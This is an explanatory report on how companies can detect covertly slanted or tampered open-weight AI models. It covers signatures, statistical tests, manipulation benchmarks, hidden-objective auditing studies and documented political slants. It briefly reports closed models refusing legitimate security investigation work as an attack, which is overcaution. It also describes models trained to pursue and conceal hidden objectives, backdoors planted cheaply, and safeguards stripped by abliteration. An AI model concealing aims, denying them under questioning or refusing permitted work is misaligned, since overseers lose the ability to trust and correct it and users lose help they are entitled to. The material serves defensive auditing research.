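If the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a downloader can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. The hash is a number of fixed length, typically 256 bits, computed from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

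The weak point is where the hash comes from. Someone who can replace the file on a download page can often replace the hash next to it. A digital signature fixes this as follows:

1. The developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. The developer computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature.
3. The downloader computes the hash of the file that arrived.
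4. The downloader uses the public key to check that the signature fits that hash.

If someone has changed the file, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can make a new one without the private key. Large models are split into many files, so the developer can sign a list of the files' hashes instead. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, proposes this kind of signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users.

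Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that companies do this check first. Scovetta (2026) announced their joint guidance for Microsoft on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies advise users to "establish provenance before behavior", because even extensive testing can only show how a model behaves. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

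That order also makes practical sense because test results apply only to the file tested. If the savings company records the hash on the day of its tests, it can check a year later that it is still running the same model.

A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the private key signed it, but it doesn't show what the weights do. If the original developer had trained the model to favour the Alder Fund before signing it, the signature would still be valid.

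Signatures don't help much with declared fine-tunes either. The hash of the savings company's finance copy was bound to differ from the original's. If the uploader signs the copy, the company can confirm that it has the uploader's file, but in the worrying case the uploader added the slant.

A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Many people download compressed copies, in which someone has rounded the weights to fit the model on a smaller machine, and rounding changes the hash. The company can sometimes check such a copy by compressing the original with the same tool and settings. If the process is exactly repeatable, the result will have the same hash as a compressed copy of the unmodified model.

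In principle, each person who changes a model could sign the new version along with a record of the version it came from. That would give the company a full history only if everyone in the chain took part and told the truth. Microsoft, which opposes banning open weights, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

A download site's security scan looks for malicious code. It has no reason to flag a preference for Alder, which isn't a program, though some companies may think the scan covers this too. One common format for model files, Pickle, can run code on the user's computer as soon as someone opens the file, and attackers have exploited that. Help Net Security quotes researchers at the security firm F5 Labs who warn against treating a site's scan as a guarantee even against malicious code.

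The check also covers only the file. A host can load an authentic model and then steer it, select among its replies, or add instructions to the prompt. The saver can't check anything because she never sees the file.

### Does it behave differently from the original?

The natural way to check whether a copy has been modified is a paired test, in which the tester gives the original and the copy the same prompts, under the same standing instructions and reasoning setting, and compares the answers. A model's answers vary partly at random, so each model has to answer a question several times before a difference means much. Whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.

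How many prompts this takes depends on what the tester is looking for. As an illustration, suppose the copy does something plainly wrong on 1 prompt in 10,000. If p is that rate, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that must be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

With p = 1/10,000, the answer is about 30,000 prompts.

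A company can afford to run 30,000 prompts, but recognising the bad answers is harder. If the company uses another model as a judge, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers, there will be about 300 false alarms along with three real ones. A person can read 303 answers and pick out the three if they recommend robbing a bank, but probably not if they are mediocre financial advice. Comparing the number of alarms with the original model's wouldn't help much, because by the usual statistical standards it would take over 15 million prompts per model to tell an alarm rate of 1.01% from one of 1%.

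The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If the copy misbehaves only in circumstances that the tester never includes, running more prompts of the same kind won't reveal the misbehavior.

A slant like the savings assistant's is different because it appears only in the totals. If the share of test cases in which the model recommends Alder rises from 30% to 34%, the number of cases needed for each model is

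n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models don't really differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 2,130 cases per model. They have to be properly different cases, since 2,130 rewordings of one saver's question would only show how the models treat that saver.

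That is a small job for a computer. A common slant is therefore much easier to find than a rare outburst, if the tester thinks to count recommendations of Alder. A tester who doesn't know which fund to suspect could count recommendations of every fund. Checking 200 funds at once requires a stricter threshold, because some will differ by chance, and raises the number of cases needed to detect the same shift to about 5,500. The main difficulty is thinking of everything to count, since a finance model could also favour an insurer, a type of mortgage or frequent trading.

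### Testing it on people

A change in a model's answers may not change what people think or do. The only direct test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to talk to the original model or the modified copy.

For another illustration, suppose people rate their interest in Alder from 0 to 100 after the conversation, and the copy raises the average rating by 3 points compared with the original. That is about a third of the average effect in the large political experiments. Let δ be the difference between the groups and σ the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. If σ is 25, then with the same 5% two-sided test and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is

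n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² = 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 9 ≈ 1,090

The experiment would need about 2,180 people in total, slightly more than took part in the bookshop experiment with hidden sponsorship. Because δ is squared in the formula, detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many people. The tester can reduce the number needed by also asking for a rating before the conversation. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first lowers the requirement to about 560 people per group.

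A large bank or a government institute could run this experiment, but a small savings company is unlikely to run it for every model it downloads. The result would cover only the questions people discussed. An experiment with 80% power to detect a 3-point shift would also miss a real shift of that size one time in five, so finding no significant difference wouldn't rule out a modified copy.

### What counts as neutral

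To detect a subtle bias, a tester has to decide what a neutral adviser would have recommended, because the bias is only a departure from that advice. A tester learns very little from finding that an assistant recommends Alder to 34% of savers, since Alder may be right for 34% of savers. A crude bias can be detected without a comparison, because advice to put everything into one company's shares is bad by any standard.

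The original model is the obvious baseline for testing a claim that a copy is unchanged, but comparing the two can reveal only slants that somebody added later. If the original already leans toward Alder, both models will give similar answers and the test won't detect the slant.

Another reason the original is a poor baseline for the finance copy is that the copy was fine-tuned to give different financial advice. If it mentions managed funds more often, the cause could be better training or a preference for Alder. A second finance model, made from the same base by an unconnected developer, would be a better comparison. It would share the general effects of financial training but probably not the preference for Alder.

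The company could also write cases in which one fund is better for the saver, given stated assumptions about fees, returns and time, and record which fund each model chooses. Every model will make mistakes. Many of those made by a model without a slant should be scattered across the funds, whereas a slanted model will make too many in Alder's favour. Swapping the funds' names is another check that doesn't require the original model.

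These standards are easier to set for fees than for most topics people ask about. No formula gives the neutral answer to a question about immigration, so a tester who measures political slant has to justify the baseline as well as the measurement.

### Could a benchmark find it?

A ready-made set of tests would save each company this work. For manipulation, the closest thing to one is CogManip, the benchmark with 1,000 simulated conversations per model. Its judge scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Yue and colleagues found that four of the 13 models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. The other nine scored significantly lower.

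None of these was a tampered copy, as far as anyone knows, so a high score alone isn't a sign of tampering. A company would have to run the benchmark on both the original and the copy. It would also need to use its own standing instructions, because Yue and colleagues found that both benign and malicious instructions strongly affected DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics.

The benchmark would work best on a copy that had become pushy or emotional. Yue and colleagues estimated how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement, and correlated this with the use of each strategy. Emotional blackmail was strongly associated with a loss of independence (a correlation of −0.81), as was encouraging dependency (−0.73). For obfuscation, the strategy most like quietly playing down Alder's fees, the correlation was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

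Obfuscation may not work, or the measure may miss this kind of harm, since a simulated user can hardly object to a fact it never received. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so a trick it can't recognise could go unnoticed in both roles. Fourteen human annotators checked some of the judging by scoring 1,680 of the samples, with two people on each. But they weren't receiving the advice themselves, and in the experiment on hidden aims in everyday advice, ratings of how manipulative a conversation looked barely predicted how much people changed their minds.

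Companies are now building broader test suites. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). It includes shared definitions of risks, tests for them and further training to reduce them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also uses the two companies' list of risks in a public safety index, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and still helps with legitimate ones.

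That is useful for finding copies that have lost their safeguards. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact, and a test of refusals would often reveal that. But a savings assistant could refuse to help with fraud, explain pensions well and still recommend Alder too often. Detecting that bias requires measuring something other than refusals and helpfulness. Another drawback of public tests is that a modifier can run them before uploading the copy.

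### Does it contain a hidden aim?

A changed recommendation could come from an aim, a habit or a mistake. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a contest that Anthropic researchers held to test whether auditors can find a model's aim. One team trained a model with a secret objective. Four other teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had acquired it, had to investigate the model and report what was wrong.

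The objective was based on how developers train chatbots, with a reward model that imitates human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot might learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They taught their chatbot about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. They also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

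They then had to show that the model had learned something more general than 47 separate bad habits. It also exploited the remaining five mistakes, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When it read a news article about a new mistake, it began exploiting that one as well. This fits their definition of an objective, which is behaviour that consistently serves some end across many settings, including new ones. An objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

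The same approach would be useful for the savings assistant. A model with only a narrow habit would overrate Alder when comparing funds, while one with the aim of helping Alder might also write a customer a weak letter of complaint about Alder's fees, or advise her against moving her money elsewhere. An auditor could try tasks like these without knowing how the model was trained.

Three of the four teams could examine the model's internals and a representative sample of its training data. All three found the objective. They did so by finding the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes, using two main routes:

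- Some used a sparse autoencoder to search the model's internal state for features that were highly active on the incriminating documents.
- Some pressed the model with elaborate questions until it revealed information that helped them.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search for documents with related meanings would also have worked.

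The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API, and it didn't find the objective. The organisers had included this team partly to check that the task wasn't too easy.

The contest is encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but none of the teams had the same access as a company that downloads an open-weight model. Such a company can examine the model's internals, which the API team couldn't, but it usually lacks the training data, in which the successful teams found their answer. The contest therefore doesn't show whether such a company would succeed.

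Marks and colleagues give other reasons for caution. The secret was probably easier to find than a real one, because some documents stated it outright, whereas a real bias may come from many examples that each look harmless. But it may have been harder to find in one respect, because they had trained the model to hide it. Four teams with different skills and sizes are too few to rank the methods.

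*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) likewise found that auditors who can only talk to a model often miss a loyalty it acts on in narrow circumstances.

### Trying again on an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that doesn't write a reasoning trace, and published the trained model for others to study. They tried several auditing methods themselves, knowing what there was to find, rather than holding another contest.

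They first had Claude question the model over several turns. Partway through training, before it was trained to conceal its secret, the model often confessed. When a user in one conversation asked why it had given a probability as both a percentage and odds, it blamed a flaw in the reward models. The finished version said it found the format helpful. Its confessions fell almost to zero, even when Claude already knew the secret and asked about it specifically. A company that asks its savings assistant whether it prefers Alder should therefore put little trust in a denial.

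They also tried two methods that take the model out of its usual role. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, it completes a description of an assistant that is behaving strangely. Marks and colleagues had got relevant information this way in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts respectively. Even at the lower rate, about 250 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Sheshadri and colleagues got almost nothing from either method in 100 attempts each. Bad luck could explain this for the first method, since something that works 1.2% of the time fails 100 times in a row about 30% of the time, but it is not a plausible explanation for the second.

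Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. They ranked its features by activity just before the model replied and examined the top 20. One was active wherever the model exploited a supposed mistake, such as by adding an unnecessary decimal place or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about those mistakes.

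An auditor who found this feature would have good reason to think that some odd, apparently unrelated habits had a common cause. But in the ordinary Llama, the feature was mostly active on scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so it had no clear label. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised its importance because they already knew the objective, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to it.

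### Comparing the copy's internals with the original's

A company that has both the original and suspect weights can begin by subtracting one set from the other. The difference shows which layers changed and by how much. It can also show the training method, because an adapter leaves an unusually simple pattern. With a rank-one adapter, the smallest kind, every row of the difference in a weight matrix is a multiple of the same row. Ordinary training of all the weights rarely produces such a regular pattern.

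Comparing a model's weights with the original's can quickly expose an uploader who falsely claims to have changed nothing. It is less useful for judging what a declared change does, because the difference is itself a large table of numbers. The size of the change is also a poor guide to its effect. In one backdoor experiment described by Help Net Security, researchers altered only about 0.02% of a model's weights.

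The company can learn more by comparing what the two models do internally with the same text. If h is a model's internal state at a chosen layer, averaging the difference over many texts gives

d = average of (h_copy − h_original)

The direction d is a summary of how the modification has shifted the model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder makes the comparison easier to read. It approximates each state as a sum of features,

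h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. The tester looks for features whose strengths differ most between the models, then reads the texts that activate them to work out what they represent.

The clearest success of this kind is OpenAI's "toxic persona" study, which used steering to confirm which of the changed features controlled the misbehaviour. But its problem was easier than the savings company's. Wang's team knew that the model misbehaved and had plenty of bad answers to test the features against. The misbehaviour was also broad, whereas a four-point lean toward one fund might hardly affect any feature, and the change might be hard to distinguish from the many legitimate effects of training on finance.

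The company could try to cancel out those legitimate effects. It could run both models on a text about Alder and on the same text with Birch, the cheaper index fund, in Alder's place, and calculate

(h_copy − h_original) for Alder − (h_copy − h_original) for Birch

General changes in how the copy handles financial text would affect both terms and mostly cancel out. The remainder would be specific to the funds' names. This example only illustrates the idea, and it is an open question whether such a comparison could detect so slight a preference in a real model.

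Compressed copies are harder to compare with the original because rounding changes nearly every weight a little. The company should compress the original in the same way before comparing them, or the differences it finds may come from rounding.

### When there is no clean original

Many of these tests require an unaltered version that the company can trust, and it may not have one. The uploader may not say which model the copy came from, or may have merged several models whose histories are unclear. The developer may have withdrawn the original. Even if the original is available, it may already have the slant.

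Nothing in the file can rule out that last case, because the original is clean only in the sense that nobody has changed it since its release. The F5 Labs researchers, writing about Chinese models, note that outsiders have no guarantee that nobody interfered with the training. They add that models from other countries have security limitations too.

Without an original, the company can still compare the copy with unrelated models, but small differences are hard to interpret because unmodified models from different developers also differ from each other, as the spread of CogManip scores shows. The comparison can also give false reassurance. If Alder's marketing is widespread online, every model may have learned to favor Alder, and the slanted copy will look normal.

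Consistency tests are more reliable. If changing only a fund's name changes the recommendation, something is wrong, regardless of how other models behave. Testers can also use questions whose right answer can be calculated, which don't require the original model for comparison. For both kinds of test, they have to name the suspect product or topic, so the tests are better for checking suspected manipulation than for discovering it.

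Auditors can also do some work on a model's internals without an unmodified copy for comparison. The auditors in Anthropic's contest didn't need one because they could connect the model's features to its training data. A company without the training data could train a sparse autoencoder on the suspect model, but it would have a very long list of features and no indication of which ones somebody had added.

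### A lean still needs an explanation

If the company finds that its copy favours Alder, it still doesn't know whether the uploader planted the preference or caused it by accident. It should probably stop using the model either way, but the uploader's intent affects whether it should warn others about the uploader and whether it should expect further problems that someone has carefully hidden.

An auditor can try to separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the model overrates Alder because it misreads how Alder presents its fees, presenting every fund's fees the same way should remove the lean. If the lean remains, misreading is a less likely cause. The auditor should choose these changes in advance, because someone who tries enough variations will eventually find one in which the lean disappears, and can then dismiss almost any lean as confusion.

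Evidence of intent may be easier to find outside the model. Records of payments from Alder to the uploader would be better evidence than another month of tests, and so would the training data, if the uploader agreed to share it. A refusal would at least be a reason to choose another model.

Testing may also be unable to find some modifications, even in principle. Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, certain kinds of machine-learning model can be given a backdoor that no practical test will detect.

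More ordinary obstacles will usually come first. A deployer who wants the slant won't look for it. An outsider who suspects the savings app can open an account and ask it questions, but can't inspect the model file or run the original model under the same hidden instructions. The best test available to them is probably to ask a large number of questions that differ only in the fund's name or fee.

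### What each test needs

The tests differ in what access they require. "Helpful" means that the test can work without something but gives a clearer result with it.

| Test | Model file | Original model | Reasoning trace | Internals | Human subjects | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Yes | No, only the published hash or key | No | No | No | Nobody has changed the file since its developer or uploader published it |
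| Random prompts | No, a running copy is enough | Helpful | Helpful | No | No | A recognisable behaviour is probably rarer than a given rate on similar prompts |
| Paired questions | No, a running copy is enough | Yes | Helpful | No | No | The copy favours something more often than the original does |
| Swapped names or fees | No, a running copy is enough | No | Helpful | No | No | A detail that shouldn't matter changes the advice |
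| Opinion experiment | No, a running copy is enough | Yes | No | No | Yes, often over 1,000 per group | Talking to the copy affects people differently |
| Manipulation benchmark | No, a running copy is enough | Yes, to show a change | Helpful | No | No | Recognisable manipulative tactics have become more common |
| Questioning the model | No, a running copy is enough | No | Helpful | No | No | There is a lead to follow if it confesses, and very little if it denies |
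| Subtracting the weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Where the copy differs, by how much and sometimes by what method |
| Comparing internal states | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Which features have changed, and whether they control a known behaviour |
| Audit with training data | Yes | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | No | A hidden aim and its likely source, if the data reveal it |

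## Have slanted or altered open-weight models been found in use?

Slanted open-weight models and copies that third parties have altered are both in wide use. But the slants that researchers have measured are mostly political ones from the original developer or the training data, and uploaders openly advertise most of the known alterations. None of the evaluations, studies and news reports discussed here describes a confirmed case of someone altering an open-weight reasoning model to covertly manipulate its users. This evidence is fairly direct, because much of it concerns models that people download, including reasoning models. It shows what the models write, but it doesn't show whether their writing changes readers' minds.

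### Political slants from the developer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three DeepSeek models in 2025: the reasoning model R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with three closed American models and the open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI tested for political slant with 190 free-response questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

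The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap is less dramatic in absolute terms. V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the difference, and anyone who downloads the model gets the same slant.

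CAISI tested Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It scored each answer by the percentage of party talking points the answer agreed with, so agreeing with one of four would score 25%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports average scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. There was very little slant in Spanish or Arabic, so testing only in Spanish would have missed nearly all of it. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi's scores aren't comparable with the published DeepSeek scores, because CAISI expanded its set of questions after publishing those.

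Developers in China have a legal reason to build in some of this slant. Since August 2023, public AI services in mainland China have been barred from generating content that, among other things, incites subversion of state power, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). This explains the models' refusals better than their praise. The rules exempt research and products that don't serve the mainland public, and anoni.net found no provision specifically about publishing weights. But if a company trains one model for both the Chinese market and public download, the restrictions would affect everyone who uses it.

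In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, looked for signs of praise in the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3. He asked the model about China's international reputation and started its reasoning trace with a reference to how it had been fine-tuned to describe China. Qwen3 continued with a list of rules, such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. When he substituted the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the list called for neutrality instead. Because only the country had changed, the contrast suggests that Qwen3 was trained to treat China more favorably. But the opening assumed that such rules existed, so the model may have generated plausible ones that weren't part of its training.

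### The October 2026 tests of Qwen

On 2 October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The finding came from tests by Hirundo, an Israeli startup that evaluates and fixes open-weight models for other organisations and was about to publish its own "Westernized" Qwen. Later that month, Hirundo reported that 46.6% of an original Qwen model's answers to 500 test questions contained censorship, bias or propaganda, compared with 4.0% for Hirundo's modified version.

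Another company, Interpretic AI, put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. A language model judged 86.7% of the answers to be censored, compared with 3.5% for Interpretic's own modified version. anoni.net points out that Interpretic doesn't say which model did the judging or whether a person checked any of the answers.

Both companies benefit if the original looks bad and their own version looks good. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either set of results and no response from the Qwen team. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but work by people with less at stake supports the general finding. A paper in *PNAS Nexus*, from which Interpretic took its questions, found that models developed in China refused more political questions than models developed elsewhere and gave shorter, less accurate answers. In May 2025, SpeechMap,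 a public research project, found broad censorship in the earlier Qwen3 models, and the censorship was most thorough in Chinese.

Hirundo also reported a slant that nobody could notice from a single answer. It repeatedly asked a Qwen coding model to write the same web service, changing only the sentence identifying the client. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

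Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone introduced these differences on purpose. It tested one model on one task, chosen because the gap was clearest there in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the effect is probably weaker on other tasks. But another security company had found something similar in a reasoning model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts included topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

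The pattern in the insecure code is similar to the savings assistant's preference for the Alder Fund, though insecure code isn't manipulation, because it doesn't work by influencing anyone's judgement. Small models write insecure code for everyone, so each program looks ordinary, and the disadvantage to one group appears only when someone compares many programs.

### How independent is CAISI?

CAISI had political instructions to examine Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for tests of their capabilities and alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

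In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored models, so he has an interest in the argument. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, left out other open models, and never tested American models for American bias. The complaint about open models is only partly right, because CAISI tested gpt-oss, which has open weights. The complaint about American bias is fair, because a test that looks only for Chinese government narratives can't show that Chinese models are more biased overall. Such a test can still show that they repeat those narratives more often, which is the narrower claim that matters here.

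CAISI has since stopped publishing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd asked the administration in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November, the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

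Even before the halt, at least one major evaluation no longer covered political slant. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers capabilities and cost but has no results on party narratives.

### Slants from the training data

A model can also pick up a political slant that nobody at the company wanted. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six linked studies to trace how this could happen.

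Researchers took about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected and searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of a public training dataset. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, almost 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

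To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained versions of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training. They trained each version on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or a random selection from the web. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

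The same pattern appears in closed American models. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in English and Chinese, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had research assistants choose the one more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions weren't about China. With a language model as judge, the figures ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese-language answer was judged more favourable, not the size of the difference.

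Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. The researchers can't examine the closed models' training data, and they acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations. None of the models named here is a reasoning model, though the team repeated three of the studies on newer models for its website.

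A pro-government answer from a Chinese model may come from Chinese-language training text, so it doesn't prove that the developer wanted one. But results in the *PNAS Nexus* paper suggest that developers' choices matter too, at least for refusals. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, though this difference was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

Waight and colleagues think the influence of state media has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state scripted those articles for human readers, and chatbots later learned from them. By contrast, according to an essay in Prospect, researchers in France in 2024 discovered the "Pravda network", a large set of AI-powered news sites whose pro-Kremlin stories are meant to get into language models and Wikipedia. This slant would be deliberate, but the people creating it never touch the model and may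 not know which models will learn from their text.

It is less clear how well this works. Researchers at the Institute of the Estonian Language tested models on Kremlin narratives in Estonian, English and Russian. ERR News' *Estonian study finds AI models still vulnerable to propaganda prompts* reports that open models such as Llama and Mistral did worse than the best closed ones, especially in Russian. Weaker models' results differed by up to 15 percentage points between languages, while the top models' results hardly differed.

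The problems mostly appeared when the user asked a loaded question or tried to get biased content, which made some models up to twice as likely to repeat Kremlin talking points. In those cases the user is partly steering the model, which is different from a model subtly manipulating its user. The Estonian researchers suspect that propaganda in Russian-language training data is partly responsible, but the reported tests didn't trace the models' answers to particular texts.

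### Copies that third parties have altered

Altered copies of open-weight models are common, though nobody has a definite count. Alibaba says developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, according to *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet. Alibaba's number may be larger because it includes copies on other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Most are probably harmless adaptations for a particular language, industry or smaller computer.

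Estimates of how many copies have lost their safeguards also differ. CBS News' earlier search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 results. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, found more than 29,000 repositories on the site that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Abliteration is only one way to make a model stop refusing, so a search for that word misses models that were retrained instead. The same altered model can also appear in several repositories at different levels of compression. Both counts rely on uploaders' descriptions, so they leave out any copy whose uploader doesn't mention the change.

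Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. One complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail, and three in five models failed. Unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, but every abliterated model failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. The group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models, except for one extremist chatbot.

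Hugging Face replied that an abliterated model isn't necessarily harmful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company used Chinese open-weight models to investigate because advanced closed models misclassified the work as an attack and refused to help.

These models are poor evidence of manipulation, since their makers advertise the change and it makes the models more obedient to the user. But they do show that altered copies become available quickly. Abliterated versions of popular models appear within three days of release, and Tech Against Terrorism found copies advertised as an abliterated Alibaba model within one day. Someone who wanted to spread a covertly slanted model could offer it as an uncensored one. Downloaders would expect it to behave differently from the original, and a test of refusals would find only the advertised change.

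### Retraining that its makers announce

Some third parties have changed a model's political answers and said so. The best-known example is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity published in February 2025. It is a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided or answered with the Chinese government's position. The name refers to the year of American independence, which makes the purpose fairly obvious. Huawei and Zhejiang University also produced a version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, as Ticong notes. The modified Qwen models from Hirundo and Interpretic are more recent examples of openly declared changes.

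Users can find out what the modifier wanted, so none of this is subtle manipulation. But R1 1776 shows that a company other than the developer can change the opinions a leading reasoning model expresses and distribute the result. A modifier with a hidden aim could use similar training without announcing it.

A modifier's declaration also describes the intended change, which may differ from the actual one. Hirundo reported that the three gaps in code security were no longer significant in its modified model, but another comparison still showed a gap for the American contractor. Interpretic cautions that an answer with substance isn't necessarily correct. It also tested the political questions only in Chinese, so its figures don't cover the modified model's answers in English.

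Someone could also shift a model toward their own politics while calling it neutral. Some users would welcome the change because they share those politics, and they would have little reason to check the claim of neutrality.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

The published record discussed here contains no confirmed case of a covertly manipulative copy of an open-weight model in real use. Researchers have shown that they can plant backdoors in open models cheaply. According to Help Net Security, the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid one in a small Qwen model as a demonstration, using a public dataset and a rented chip. That backdoor made the model hand over credentials rather than persuade anyone.

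How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that at least one case exists. Let d be the probability that an existing case would have become public by now. If no case has become public, the probability that one exists is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50%. The lack of reports lowers the probability to about 9% if a real case would have come to light nine times in ten, but only to about 47% if it would have come to light one time in ten.

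For a slight commercial slant, d is probably low, partly because there are so many copies. If 30 of the 300,000 models derived from Alibaba's had a hidden slant, and researchers picked 1,000 at random and tested them thoroughly, the chance of including at least one slanted model would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. The sample would also exclude any copies that a company modifies and runs on its own servers.

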